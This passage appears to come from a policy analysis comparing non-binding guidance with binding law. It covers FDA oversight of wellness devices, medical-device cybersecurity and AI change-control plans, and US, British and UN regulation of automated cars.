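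The risk of a falsely low blood-pressure reading was the same in January as in July. The FDA relies on validation to address this risk but sets no specific requirements for it. At a town hall on the wellness guidance, the FDA said that manufacturers may test their own products, that it encourages them to publish the results, and that it may ask for a summary if they do not. WHOOP said it trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and checked the results against clinical readings, according to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*. Even with that much data, a model can be accurate on average and still read low for people with high blood pressure, who are the ones at risk.

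The conditions also limit how clearly a product can warn its user. A wellness band may suggest seeing a doctor when a reading is out of range, but it may not name a disease, give the clinical threshold or use colours that mark the result as abnormal. The FDA does not intend to enforce the duty to report injuries either, so it may hear little about misleading readings. But requiring clearance would keep some of these products off the market, and the FDA noted that high blood pressure often has no symptoms. An imperfect estimate on the wrist may be the only warning for someone who never visits a doctor.

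Officials have sometimes described the policy more loosely than its text supports. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said on television that companies whose device or software is "simply providing information" can do so without FDA regulation, JD Supra reported. A developer relying on that statement could miss most of the policy's conditions. The FDA still regulates blood-pressure devices with a medical purpose, and it does not plan to reclassify products it has already authorised. Companies that went through clearance now compete with cheaper rivals that did not, though only cleared products can claim to be fit for clinical use.

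The FDA has continued to loosen its guidance. On January 7 it withdrew a 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of medical software, Sheppard Mullin reported. The corrected decision-software text still refers developers to a document of that title but links to the international regulators' version. In September, the FDA's web page for *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) still listed the January text as final. The agency also plans to use enforcement discretion in a pilot that would gather data on digital health devices used in a federal payment programme, according to the Congressional Research Service. In the same analysis, the Service found that the wellness guidance does not specifically address products that use AI, and that the line between a wellness chatbot and a mental-health device remains unclear.

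## Medical-device guidance that Congress turned into law

In December 2022 Congress added two sections to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, based on ideas the FDA had first tried in nonbinding documents. Section 524B covers the cybersecurity of medical devices. Section 515C lets a manufacturer agree with the FDA in advance on future changes to a device, which matters most for AI software. Congress also considered giving the FDA explicit power over tests that laboratories develop for their own use, but decided against it. The FDA tried to regulate those tests anyway and lost in court.

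### Cybersecurity before the statute

Infusion pumps, patient monitors and many other hospital devices connect to networks, and an attacker who gets into one may be able to change a dose or silence an alarm. In FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2014), the agency recommended that manufacturers include five things in an application to sell a device:

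- an analysis of the security risks, with reasons for each protection
- a table linking the protections to the risks
- a plan for software updates
- an account of how the software would stay free of malware until it left the manufacturer's control
- instructions for users on matters such as firewalls

Four years later, the inspector general of the FDA's parent department examined how reviewers used this advice. HHS OIG's *FDA Should Further Integrate Its Review of Cybersecurity* drew on interviews and 22 applications that the FDA had cleared or approved in 2016. Reviewers often had to ask for missing security documents, and manufacturers almost always sent enough to satisfy them. The checklist that staff used to turn away incomplete applications had no security item. The FDA agreed to add one, which the inspector general recorded as done by February 2020. Because the sample included only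 successful applications, it could not show how often the FDA refused one. Reed Smith's *FDA vows to update cybersecurity guidance* (2018) notes that the agency had rejected some devices at the final stage over weak security.

The FDA still said it lacked a clear mandate, telling Congress in its budget request for 2023 that no statute "expressly requires medical device manufacturers to address cybersecurity". Dempsey (2022), in *Medical Device Security Offers Proving Ground for Cybersecurity Action*, quoted this but argued that the FDA's power to ensure that devices are safe and effective already covered security. Both positions have some merit. A reviewer could refuse an insecure pump as unsafe, but had to make that case device by device, and a manufacturer that sent no plan for updates had broken no explicit rule.

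Meanwhile, the FDA drafted a replacement for its guidance in 2018, never finalised it, and published another draft in April 2022. By Dempsey's count, the existing guidance and the two drafts ran to 9, 24 and 49 pages, and the 2022 draft recommended at least 46 specific security controls. All of these were optional, including the ability to patch a device after sale. The 2022 draft drew more than 1,800 comments, according to RAPS's *FDA cybersecurity draft guidance draws concern from patients, industry*.

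### What Congress made binding

Section 524B, titled *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code, applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. Congress took a few items from the long list in the FDA's guidance and made them compulsory.

| | 2014 guidance | Section 524B | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
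| Flaws found after sale | Summarise the plan for updates | Submit a plan for finding, fixing and disclosing them | Name the staff responsible, the sources they monitor and the timetable |
| Patches | Covered by the same plan | Issue them on a justified regular cycle, and as soon as possible for critical flaws | Set the cycle by risk; a surgical robot may need a different one from a thermometer |
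| List of software components | Not mentioned | Give it to the FDA | Make it machine-readable and give it to users too |
| Overall security | Justify the protections chosen | "Reasonable assurance" that the device is secure | Detailed advice on passwords, encryption, testing and much else |

The enacted law is narrower than the bill that the House of Representatives had passed in June, which Dempsey quotes. The House bill covered devices that had software, could connect to the internet or had vulnerable features, while the final law covers only devices that meet all three conditions. The House bill would have put the list of software components on the product's labelling, but the final law requires manufacturers to send the list to the FDA instead. The House bill also let the FDA add requirements and did not specify how, whereas the final law allows the agency to add them only by regulation.

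The FDA has since recovered part of that ground through guidance. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) treats a device as able to connect to the internet if it has Bluetooth or a USB port, even if its maker never meant it to go online. Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes cyber device "select updates" guidance* calls the definition "expansive". The FDA guidance also recommends giving users the component list, but this is optional. Its reading of "cyber device", however, determines which manufacturers have the statutory duties, and since *Loper Bright* a court would interpret that term for itself. A manufacturer that needs FDA clearance this year still has little reason to spend the year litigating the definition.

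Congress also gave the department two years to hear from manufacturers, hospitals, independent repairers and patient advocates and review the 2014 guidance. The agency finished its replacement in September 2023, nine years after the original, and issued two more versions in less than two and a half years. It proposed a chapter interpreting section 524B in March 2024 and finalised it in June 2025, according to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2025). It reissued the document on February 3, 2026, the day after a new quality regulation for device makers took effect.

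The duties applied from late March 2023. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2023) said that until October 1 the agency would generally not turn away an application solely for lacking the new information, and that staff would instead help applicants fix the gaps. FDA's *CDRH Recognizes 10-Year Anniversary* explains that after that date the agency expected applications to contain everything the statute requires.

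A device can also fail at the later stage of review. Manufacturers bring most moderate-risk devices to market under section 510(k) of the Act, by showing that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. The 2026 guidance gives the example of alarm software for a nursing station that lacks the encryption needed to protect against a recently discovered threat. If the manufacturer cannot supply adequate test data, the FDA would probably find the software not equivalent to its predicate, and the company could not sell it.

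Violating section 524B is a prohibited act under the statute. Companies may also face fraud claims, because federal programmes buy many devices. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) describes security failings as a new enforcement risk under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money.

GAO noted in December 2023 that the law does not apply to devices already on the market unless a change to the device requires a new application. The FDA relies on each manufacturer's own account of the threats to its product. Dempsey doubted that the agency had enough staff to check these accounts closely, since it was handling over 20,000 device submissions a year and had asked for six more people for cybersecurity.

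### Whether manufacturers' practice improved

No published study appears to measure manufacturers' security practices the same way before and after the statute. The closest evidence covers only parts of the period.

Stern, Gordon and colleagues (2019), in *Cybersecurity features of digital medical devices*, searched the FDA's public summaries of devices cleared or approved from 2002 to 2016. Among devices with software, the share whose summaries mentioned cybersecurity rose from an average of 1.4 percent in the first decade to 5.5 percent in 2015 and 2016. The 2014 guidance may have contributed to the increase, but public concern about hacking was also growing. Summaries may also omit protections that the devices have.

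The Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC), a partnership of industry and government, asked manufacturers to rate their own cybersecurity. In its first survey, it asked 17 companies 44 questions, according to HealthITSecurity's *MDIC Releases Medical Device Security Maturity Benchmarking Report*. On a scale from 0 (not started) to 5 (optimised), the companies averaged 1.47 for risk management and 1.68 for organisation, according to Today's Medical Developments' *Medical device manufacturers proactive response to cybersecurity*. By the 2023 edition, the overall average had risen slightly from 1.51, according to MDIC's *Medical Device Cybersecurity Maturity*. With so few volunteers, the rise could simply mean that different companies answered.

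There is better evidence that reviewers now raise security problems with applicants. Blue Goat Cyber, which sells security services to device makers, examined more than 30 FDA letters asking applicants for more information. About 40 percent raised problems with the plan for handling security flaws after sale, which section 524B requires. In 30 percent, reviewers objected that a company had rated security risks by how likely an attack was instead of how easily someone could carry it out. All of these applications had known problems, so the figures don't show how common the problems are among all applications.

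### Planned changes to AI devices

The ordinary rules for device changes suit hardware better than machine learning. If a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer must normally submit a new 510(k) notification or, for a high-risk device, a supplement to its approval. A company that retrains a model every few months might have to do this each time. Leaving the model alone is legally safer, even when it performs poorly on images from hospitals' new scanners.

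In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper proposing an alternative. A manufacturer would submit two documents with its original application, one describing the changes it expected to make and the other explaining how it would make and test them. The FDA would review both once, and the manufacturer could then make those changes without returning to the agency. The paper was a request for comments, less formal than draft guidance, and the FDA acknowledged that it might need new legislation to carry out the full scheme. It nevertheless began authorising individual products with such plans. An early example, in February 2020, was Caption Health's software for guiding nurses through a heart ultrasound.

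Congress wrote these "predetermined change control plans" into law in 2022 as Section 515C. The codified text covers any device and does not mention AI. A change consistent with an FDA-authorised plan needs no new application. The device must be safe and effective without the changes, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may also set performance requirements and require labelling that is kept up to date with the changes and notification if the device stops working as intended.

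Congress allowed a later product to be compared only with the originally authorised version of an earlier device (its predicate), not with a version changed under a plan. Otherwise a competitor could base its application on a version that no reviewer had seen and change its own product under another plan, and a third company could then use that changed product as its predicate.

The FDA issued draft guidance on plans for AI devices in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. The guidance recommends that a plan have three parts. The description of modifications lists each specific change. The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks set in advance. In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change and considers how the changes affect one another.

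### Retraining an image-reading model

Suppose a company sells software that flags chest X-rays with a possible collapsed lung so that radiologists read them sooner. The FDA has cleared it with a plan that permits one kind of change, retraining on X-rays from more hospitals and machines. The software's purpose, the type of image and the model's basic design must stay the same.

The company tests every new version on 1,000 X-rays that it keeps out of training. Of these, 200 show a collapsed lung, including 40 taken with portable machines at the bedside. Under the plan, a new version must do at least as well as the cleared one on each of three measures.

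| | Cleared version | First retraining | Second retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs found, out of 200 | 180 (90%) | 188 (94%) | 186 (93%) |
| Those on portable X-rays, out of 40 | 36 (90%) | 33 (82.5%) | 37 (92.5%) |
| Other X-rays correctly left unflagged, out of 800 | 704 (88%) | 720 (90%) | 712 (89%) |
| Result under the plan | | Fails | Passes |

The first retrained version performs better overall but misses more collapsed lungs in patients X-rayed at the bedside, who are often the sickest, so the company cannot release it under the plan. The company adds portable X-rays to the training data and retrains the model. The second version passes, and the company can release it without a new application after updating the labelling and recording the results.

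If the company then trained the model to find lung tumours as well, the change would fall outside the plan, however well the model scored on tests, because the software would have a new purpose. The company would need a new application, and releasing the change without one would mean selling a device without the required clearance.

Before accepting the plan, the FDA would have reason to ask for a larger test set, because with only 40 portable X-rays, a drop of three could easily be chance. If the company keeps retraining until a version passes on the same 1,000 images, one may pass by luck, so the protocol should limit how often the company reuses them. Such a plan works only for changes that a company can describe in advance and test against a numerical target. It would be hard to write one for replacing the underlying model with a general-purpose one from an outside supplier.

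### The order of events

In both cases the FDA tried an approach in non-binding documents, asked for or anticipated legislation, and then used new guidance for the details that change. The early documents gave Congress proposals to choose from. For example, the list of software components began in the 2018 draft that the FDA never finished, and four years later Congress made a version of it compulsory. SC Media's *FDA will refuse new medical devices for cybersecurity reasons on Oct. 1* reports overwhelming support for the cybersecurity provisions among health organisations, which had asked for federal help for years.

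The two statutes had different legal effects, though. Section 524B gave the FDA an explicit ground for refusing an application, where it had previously needed to argue from general safety. Section 515C mainly removed the duty to submit a new application for changes made under a plan. Without it, a manufacturer updating its model under a plan would have relied on the FDA's willingness to treat the change as already reviewed, when the law might have required a new application. The FDA keeps control because it can refuse the plan.

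### The laboratory-test rule

Hospitals and commercial laboratories develop many of their own tests, including genetic tests for cancer. The FDA had long maintained that these were medical devices, but for decades it used its enforcement discretion not to regulate most of them. In 2014 it published draft guidance that would have phased in regulation, and it shelved the plan two years later. The VALID Act would have given the FDA explicit authority over the tests, but Congress dropped it from the December 2022 law that contained sections 524B and 515C.

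The FDA then acted without Congress. In May 2024, after notice and comment, it issued a binding regulation declaring that a diagnostic test is a device even if a laboratory makes it. It also announced that it would end its leniency towards laboratory-made tests in stages over four years. It argued that laboratories now sell complex tests nationwide and that inaccurate tests harm patients. Laboratory organisations sued.

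On March 31, 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of a federal court in Texas struck down the whole regulation. Applying *Loper Bright*, he concluded that a device is a physical article, while a laboratory-developed test is a professional service. In 1988, Congress had created a separate system for regulating laboratories. The FDA did not appeal, and in September 2025 it restored the old wording.

The FDA had followed the full procedure for a binding rule, with public comments and a long transition, but following the procedure could not make up for a lack of legal power. One trial judge's decision does not prove that the FDA's reading was wrong, and a bill's failure is weak evidence of what an older statute means. But the FDA's leniency had helped keep the question of its power out of court, since a laboratory that faced no enforcement had little reason to sue. By the time a judge considered the question,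 an industry had grown up assuming that the FDA would not intervene.

Cybersecurity was a safer subject for guidance because nobody disputed that an infusion pump was a device. The only dispute was over how much the FDA could demand of its maker. The heart-risk scores that the FDA now leaves alone are more like the laboratory tests, because a court might find that the scores were never devices.

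## Automated cars: voluntary American guidance and the British and UN alternatives

No American authority reviews cars before they are sold, as the FDA does with many medical devices. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes binding Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards on equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet these standards, a system called self-certification. NHTSA tests some cars after they go on sale and can act against a company whose certification was wrong.

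Manufacturers must also keep their cars free of defects that pose an unreasonable risk to safety, even where no standard covers the fault. A company that finds such a defect must report it, recall the cars and repair them free of charge. NHTSA can investigate a suspected defect and order a recall. This enforcement depends heavily on the agency's investigators, and the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* notes that the Transportation Department's inspector general found problems in their office in 2015 and again in 2018.

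The standards regulate the car and assume a human driver, whom the states license. Software that drives fits neither system. A developer can add sensors and a computer to a certified car and put it on public roads without asking NHTSA, because no federal standard covers how the software drives. The duty to avoid defects does apply to the software, but NHTSA usually learns of a defect only after something has gone wrong.

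### Who counts as the driver

Google wanted to build a car without a steering wheel or pedals because it thought passengers might make the car less safe by interfering. Several standards made this difficult because they refer to the "driver", whom the regulations define as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control. In November 2015 Google asked NHTSA to treat the software as the driver, or else to treat the rules about drivers as irrelevant to its car.

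In its reply of February 4, 2016, NHTSA (2016) agreed with Google that the software was the driver, reasoning that the term should refer to "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". But Google still had to show that its car met each standard.

| Subject | What the standard required | NHTSA's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | No standard expressly required one | Google could leave it out |
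| Dashboard controls | The driver must be able to reach and operate them | The software may operate them, but NHTSA had no test to confirm that it could |
| Turn signals | They must cancel when the steering wheel turns back, and by hand | The car seemed to meet the purpose of the first part but could not meet the second |
| Brakes | The driver must apply them with a foot control | The car did not comply, and only a new regulation or an exemption could help |

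NHTSA explained that an interpretation may clarify a term or draw a sharper line than the regulation does, but may not contradict the regulation's words. It therefore could not interpret a requirement for a foot-operated brake to allow control by a computer, however well the computer stopped the car. The agency acknowledged that rulemaking can be too slow to be the first response to a fast-moving technology, but it did not stretch the text for that reason. It suggested that Google apply for exemptions, which are open to manufacturers that can show an equivalent level of safety. It also limited its answers to the facts Google had described and reserved the right to change them.

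Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx called the interpretation significant but said that manufacturers still had to prove their vehicles met federal standards, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016). Google's project became the company Waymo, which built its taxi service on ordinary cars with steering wheels and pedals. Those cars met the existing standards, so the foot-brake rule stayed in place.

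### The 2016 policy and its shorter successor

NHTSA published its first full policy on automated cars in September 2016. The agency asked developers to send it a safety assessment covering fifteen areas, from cybersecurity to the software's response to a breakdown. It also raised the possibility of Congress letting it approve automated cars before they are sold.

A year later, under a new administration, the agency replaced this with a much shorter document, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*. It covered twelve areas and left out privacy, ethical choices, and registration and certification. It encouraged companies to publish their assessments instead of sending them to NHTSA, and told companies they did not have to wait for federal approval before testing or selling. A third version in 2018 kept this approach.

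The guidance covered sensible subjects, but its recommendations were undemanding. For example, developers were "encouraged to consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to monitor whether a human supervisor is paying attention. A company could follow that advice by considering such monitoring and deciding against it.

An early NHTSA announcement listed twelve companies that had published safety self-assessments, including Ford, General Motors, Uber and Waymo. By late 2019 the number had reached 16, while 62 developers held permits to test in California alone. The next year, 23 of the 66 companies with California permits had published assessments, according to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*. The index at NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* now lists 26 companies. A separate list has nine more, including Uber and Lyft, whose links NHTSA removed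 because they no longer worked. Bosch, one of the first twelve, and Tesla, which is preparing a car without pedals, are on neither list. Apple is still on the main list, although it abandoned its car project in 2024.

Ensar Becic, an investigator quoted by FreightWaves, described some of the assessments as detailed and technical and others as "marketing brochures". The guidance gave developers and readers no way to measure whether a company had achieved its safety goals, and NHTSA did not evaluate the assessments. Companies could choose the format, and some used a general safety page on their website. In its *Supporting Statements Part A VSSA*, NHTSA said the purpose was to help "support public trust and confidence" in automated vehicles, which a brochure could reasonably do.

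### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's driving software, which the company had fitted to a Volvo, failed to classify her correctly or predict her path. The car's only occupant, an operator whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone.

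The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal body that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, spent more than a year on the case. NTSB investigators concluded that nothing had blocked the operator's view for the last 5.6 seconds and that she could probably have avoided the woman or hit her more slowly if she had been watching. They also found several decisions by Uber that had made the crash more likely:

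- Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.
- About five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.
- Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the recordings.
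- Uber had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety.

None of these decisions broke a federal standard. The Volvo met every standard when it left the factory, and Uber could turn off the car's automatic braking because no standard required it. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the main cause, but listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. Arizona set no requirements for developers who tested with a person in the car. More than a year after the crash, it still had none, though it had withdrawn Uber's permission to test.

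The NTSB also criticised NHTSA, and board member Jennifer Homendy said the agency had "put technology advancement here before saving lives", according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Agency decries robotic car tests* (2019). The board recommended that NHTSA make the safety assessments compulsory for anyone testing on public roads and check whether each included enough safeguards, such as monitoring the operator.

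Making the assessments compulsory would have done little by itself. Uber published one in November 2018, and the guidance gave almost no advice on training or supervising test operators, where Uber had failed. The board's second recommendation, that somebody should read and judge the reports, has better support. Four months after the crash, Pennsylvania adopted a testing scheme that was also voluntary, but its officials reviewed every application. All six developers testing in the state applied, and officials asked each for more documents or explanations before granting a permit. State officials told investigators that companies valued the permit as a stamp of approval. When Uber resumed testing in Pennsylvania, it put two operators in each car, although the state did not require this at the speeds Uber was using. Six companies is a small sample, and the NTSB noted that nobody had comprehensively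 studied whether state schemes improved safety.

NHTSA rejected both recommendations in March 2020. NHTSA (2020) replied that developers did not agree on how to judge the safety information in an assessment, and that voluntary publication was the "best and quickest way" to improve transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider when there was more agreement.

NHTSA had a point about the software, and the NTSB accepted that it would be hard to devise a standard measure of how well a car perceives its surroundings. But a regulator can see without such a measure that a company has one operator in each car and rarely checks whether the operator is watching the road. The board was asking NHTSA to look for safety gaps of that kind.

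When NHTSA later asked for early views on a safety framework for automated driving, the NTSB attached a list of its unanswered recommendations to its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021). NHTSA's own list still shows both Tempe recommendations as open. In *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the NTSB judges that the assessments have had "a very limited benefit".

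### Compulsory crash reports

On June 29, 2021, NHTSA issued a Standing General Order requiring 108 carmakers, software companies and other firms to report certain crashes, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Unlike the guidance, the order legally binds each company that receives it. NHTSA did not need to write a regulation first, because a statute lets it demand reports and answers from any person.

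The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. Automated driving systems, which the industry calls Levels 3 to 5, do all the driving, at least in some conditions. Level 2 systems, which many ordinary new cars have, steer and control speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time.

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, made no substantive change, and the second followed in April 2023. The third, in 2025, kept the order's basic structure but eased some of the duties significantly, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Some people had expected NHTSA to repeal the order after the change of government that year. NHTSA's chief counsel said the changes would let developers "spend less time on unnecessary process while still advancing safety", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA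 loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). The current terms are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

| | Original order, 2021 | Since June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for serious crashes | One day | Five days |
| What makes a crash serious | Death, hospital treatment, an airbag, a tow-away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user hit | The same, but a tow-away counts only for automated driving systems |
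| Other crashes of automated driving systems | Monthly report of any damage | Monthly report if damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or in certain other cases, such as when no other vehicle was involved |

Suppose a car hits a parked van at low speed. Nobody is hurt and no airbag opens, but a truck has to tow the car away. If the car is a driverless taxi, its operator must report the crash within five days, but if the driver was using Level 2 assistance, the manufacturer no longer has to report it.

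The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to $139,356,994 for a related series. A company that hid 100 crashes would reach the upper limit in about 50 days, compared with about 5,000 days for a single crash. Actual penalties have been much smaller. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from General Motors' Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million and accept closer supervision.

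The reports have given NHTSA and the public a record of crashes that the voluntary assessments never supplied. However, NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash, and companies may ask to keep the written account of a crash confidential. The reports also omit how many miles each fleet has driven, so they are not enough to tell whether one company's cars crash more often than another's. The order runs until April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

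### The automatic braking promise

In March 2016, twenty carmakers that sold nearly all new cars in the United States promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on virtually all their cars and light trucks by September 1, 2022. They made the promise to NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. NHTSA estimated that the commitment would spread the technology three years sooner than a regulation could.

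Unlike guidance, the promise had no legal duty behind it, because no law required automatic braking in 2016. A carmaker that dropped out would have broken its promise but not the law.

The carmakers largely kept their promise, and about nine in ten new cars had the technology by the deadline. This was a far better result than NHTSA got from its request for safety assessments. The promise was easier to keep because manufacturers already sold the system on some models, and anyone could count the cars that had it.

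The promise also set a low performance standard. In the Insurance Institute's tests, a car approached a stationary target at 12 and then 25 mph. It passed if the system cut its speed by 10 mph in one test or 5 mph in both. A car could therefore pass by slowing from 25 to 15 mph, even if it then hit the target.

Consumer groups had petitioned NHTSA for a binding rule shortly before the promise, and the agency denied the petition in early 2017. In 2021 Congress ordered it to write one. NHTSA issued the standard in 2024 after notice and comment, estimating that it would save at least 360 lives a year.

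| | Promise of 2016 | Standard of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | September 2022 | September 2029, which NHTSA has moved to extend by two years |
| Car ahead | Slow down somewhat in tests at 12 and 25 mph | Stop without touching it from up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | Not covered | Brake for them in daylight and in the dark |
| Falling short | No legal penalty | Recall and fines |

Carmakers influenced both documents. They wrote the promise with NHTSA and the Insurance Institute, and agreed only to what they were willing to do. They commented on the standard and then asked NHTSA to reconsider it. In January 2025 their main trade association sued, arguing that available technology could not reliably meet the 62 mph requirement. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a move to extend the deadline to September 2031.

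NHTSA was therefore right that the promise would be faster than a rule, since it put a basic version of the technology into most new cars at least seven years before the binding standard takes effect. But the promise did nothing for pedestrians and little at high speed, and the agency had used it as a reason not to start on a rule that would cover both.

### American rulemaking in 2026

In June 2026, NHTSA proposed a regulation under which cars designed never to have a human driver would not need a brake pedal (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). More than ten years earlier, it had told Google that only a new regulation could remove the foot-brake requirement. The cars would still have to stop as well as other cars. The change would help Tesla, which plans to sell its Cybercab without pedals or a steering wheel, and Amazon's Zoox, whose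 taxis have four seats facing each other.

NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, also wants to remove the mirror requirement and some indirect references to steering wheels, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). These changes would remove obstacles for manufacturers but not set any standard for driving.

On July 30 NHTSA exempted Zoox from the relevant standards without waiting for the new rule. The agency had suggested in 2016 that Google might request such an exemption. Zoox can charge for rides once it has state and local approval. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reported that the exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles over two years, few compared with the 10,000 a year that Zoox's owner hopes to build. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race*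 (2026) called it the first commercial exemption for a driverless car. NHTSA had exempted Nuro's small, seatless delivery vehicle in 2020.

The agency has also begun work on a standard for how automated cars drive. It plans to list "behavioral competencies", meaning things an automated car must be able to do, and to write a test for each. Morrison told Bloomberg that manufacturers should be able to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. He hopes to finish before the presidential term ends in January 2029, but as of July 2026 the agency had not yet taken the first step, asking for public comment. The work is slow partly because manufacturers certify their own vehicles. They can only certify that a vehicle has passed a test that exists, so NHTSA needs objective, repeatable tests before it can require anything, and such tests are hard to write for behaviour as varied as driving.

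Until then the agency relies on recalls and persuasion. Waymo recently recalled thousands of cars and stopped using freeways after some of its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. In July NHTSA told developers to stop their cars from getting in the way of fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. The agency warned that a car unable to deal safely with emergency crews is "a danger to the general public". The warning is not a regulation, but it indicates what NHTSA might treat as a defect, so developers have more reason to heed it than they had with the safety assessments.

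### The British statute and its statement of principles

Britain passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. Under the Act, a car may not operate as self-driving until the government has authorised it. To be authorised, it must be able to drive itself "safely and legally", without a person watching the road. A minister must publish a statement of safety principles, which the government will use to decide whether a car is safe enough.

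The statute requires those principles to aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer overall. No minister can lower that target without a new Act. But the Act leaves open how a company shows that its car meets the target, and the minister can change the principles as testing methods improve.

A calculation shows why Parliament would not have wanted to put a test in the Act. British roads have about 1,600 deaths a year in about 330 billion miles of driving, or roughly one per 200 million miles. To be 95 percent confident that its cars were no worse than this, a company would have to drive them about 600 million miles without a death. That death rate includes crashes caused by drunk and reckless drivers, so showing that the cars matched a careful and competent driver would take even more miles. No developer can do this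 before launch, so the government will have to judge other evidence, such as simulations, track tests and less serious incidents. Experts still disagree about how to weigh that evidence, as NHTSA pointed out in 2020.

The principles impose no duties on a developer directly, but a developer cannot put its car on the road as a self-driving car unless the government, using the principles, is satisfied that it is safe. They are therefore neither regulations nor guidance in the American sense. No such approval depended on NHTSA's twelve areas, so a company lost nothing by ignoring them.

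The Act also settles the question Google put to NHTSA. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how it drives. A company must take legal responsibility for the car and keep meeting the safety test after authorisation. If it does not, the government can fine it or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Hiding safety information from the government, or giving it false information, can be a crime. If Uber had sought authorisation under a similar law, it would have had to explain, before the car carried passengers, how it managed safety. But the Tempe car was a test vehicle with an operator, and Britain mostly leaves such tests to ordinary road law and a non-binding code of practice.

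Developers had several chances to influence the Act. It grew out of a review by the Law Commissions, the official bodies that recommend legal reforms, which held three public consultations between 2018 and 2021. The Act requires the minister to consult organisations representing the industry, road users and road safety campaigners on the principles. The government gathered evidence for the principles in the summer of 2025 and planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, but it brought forward the permits for taxi-like services so that pilots could start from spring 2026. Britain's binding duty was in place years before the details, and in late 2026 no manufacturer could yet apply for full authorisation.

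### The UN regulation

Many countries take their vehicle rules from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body. Members of its 1958 agreement, including the EU, Britain and Japan, use type approval, in which an authority checks a model before sale and the other members accept the result. The United States belongs only to a separate 1998 agreement, which suits countries that use self-certification. Members of that agreement develop global technical rules, but each decides through its own procedures whether to adopt them.

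The World Forum's first regulation on automated driving, adopted in 2020, covered only systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways at speeds of up to 60 km/h. The limit soon proved too low to be of much use, and members voted in 2022 to raise it to 130 km/h. The regulation worked for a single function, but covering a taxi that drives itself around a city would have taken a great many such regulations.

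The new regulation on automated driving systems is broader, and it binds manufacturers who want approval. They must have a system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life and present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Authorities audit the company, examine the safety case and check it with tests on tracks and public roads. After sale, the manufacturer must monitor its cars and report safety problems. An accompanying interpretation document, which is easier to revise than the regulation, explains what the requirements mean and what evidence might satisfy them. This helps authorities in different countries judge the evidence in a similar way.

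This arrangement avoids NHTSA's difficulty with tests, because under type approval an authority can refuse a weak safety case even if no single test is decisive. However, two authorities may judge the same evidence differently, and because members accept each other's approvals, a manufacturer has a reason to apply to the more lenient one. The interpretation document can reduce this problem but cannot force an authority to be strict.

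Carmakers are more closely involved in Geneva than in Washington or London. The international associations of vehicle manufacturers and parts suppliers sit with government experts in the working groups that draft the text, although only governments vote. This gives the drafters technical knowledge they would otherwise lack. It also lets the companies shape the wording before the public sees a finished proposal, whereas in an American rulemaking they must put their objections on the public record.

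The working party on automated vehicles approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for a vote in June. Members of the 1958 agreement have six months to object to a new regulation before it takes effect, so after a June vote the earliest it could take effect was about the beginning of 2027. In the United States, a parallel text under the 1998 agreement would have no effect on manufacturers until NHTSA adopted it through notice and comment.

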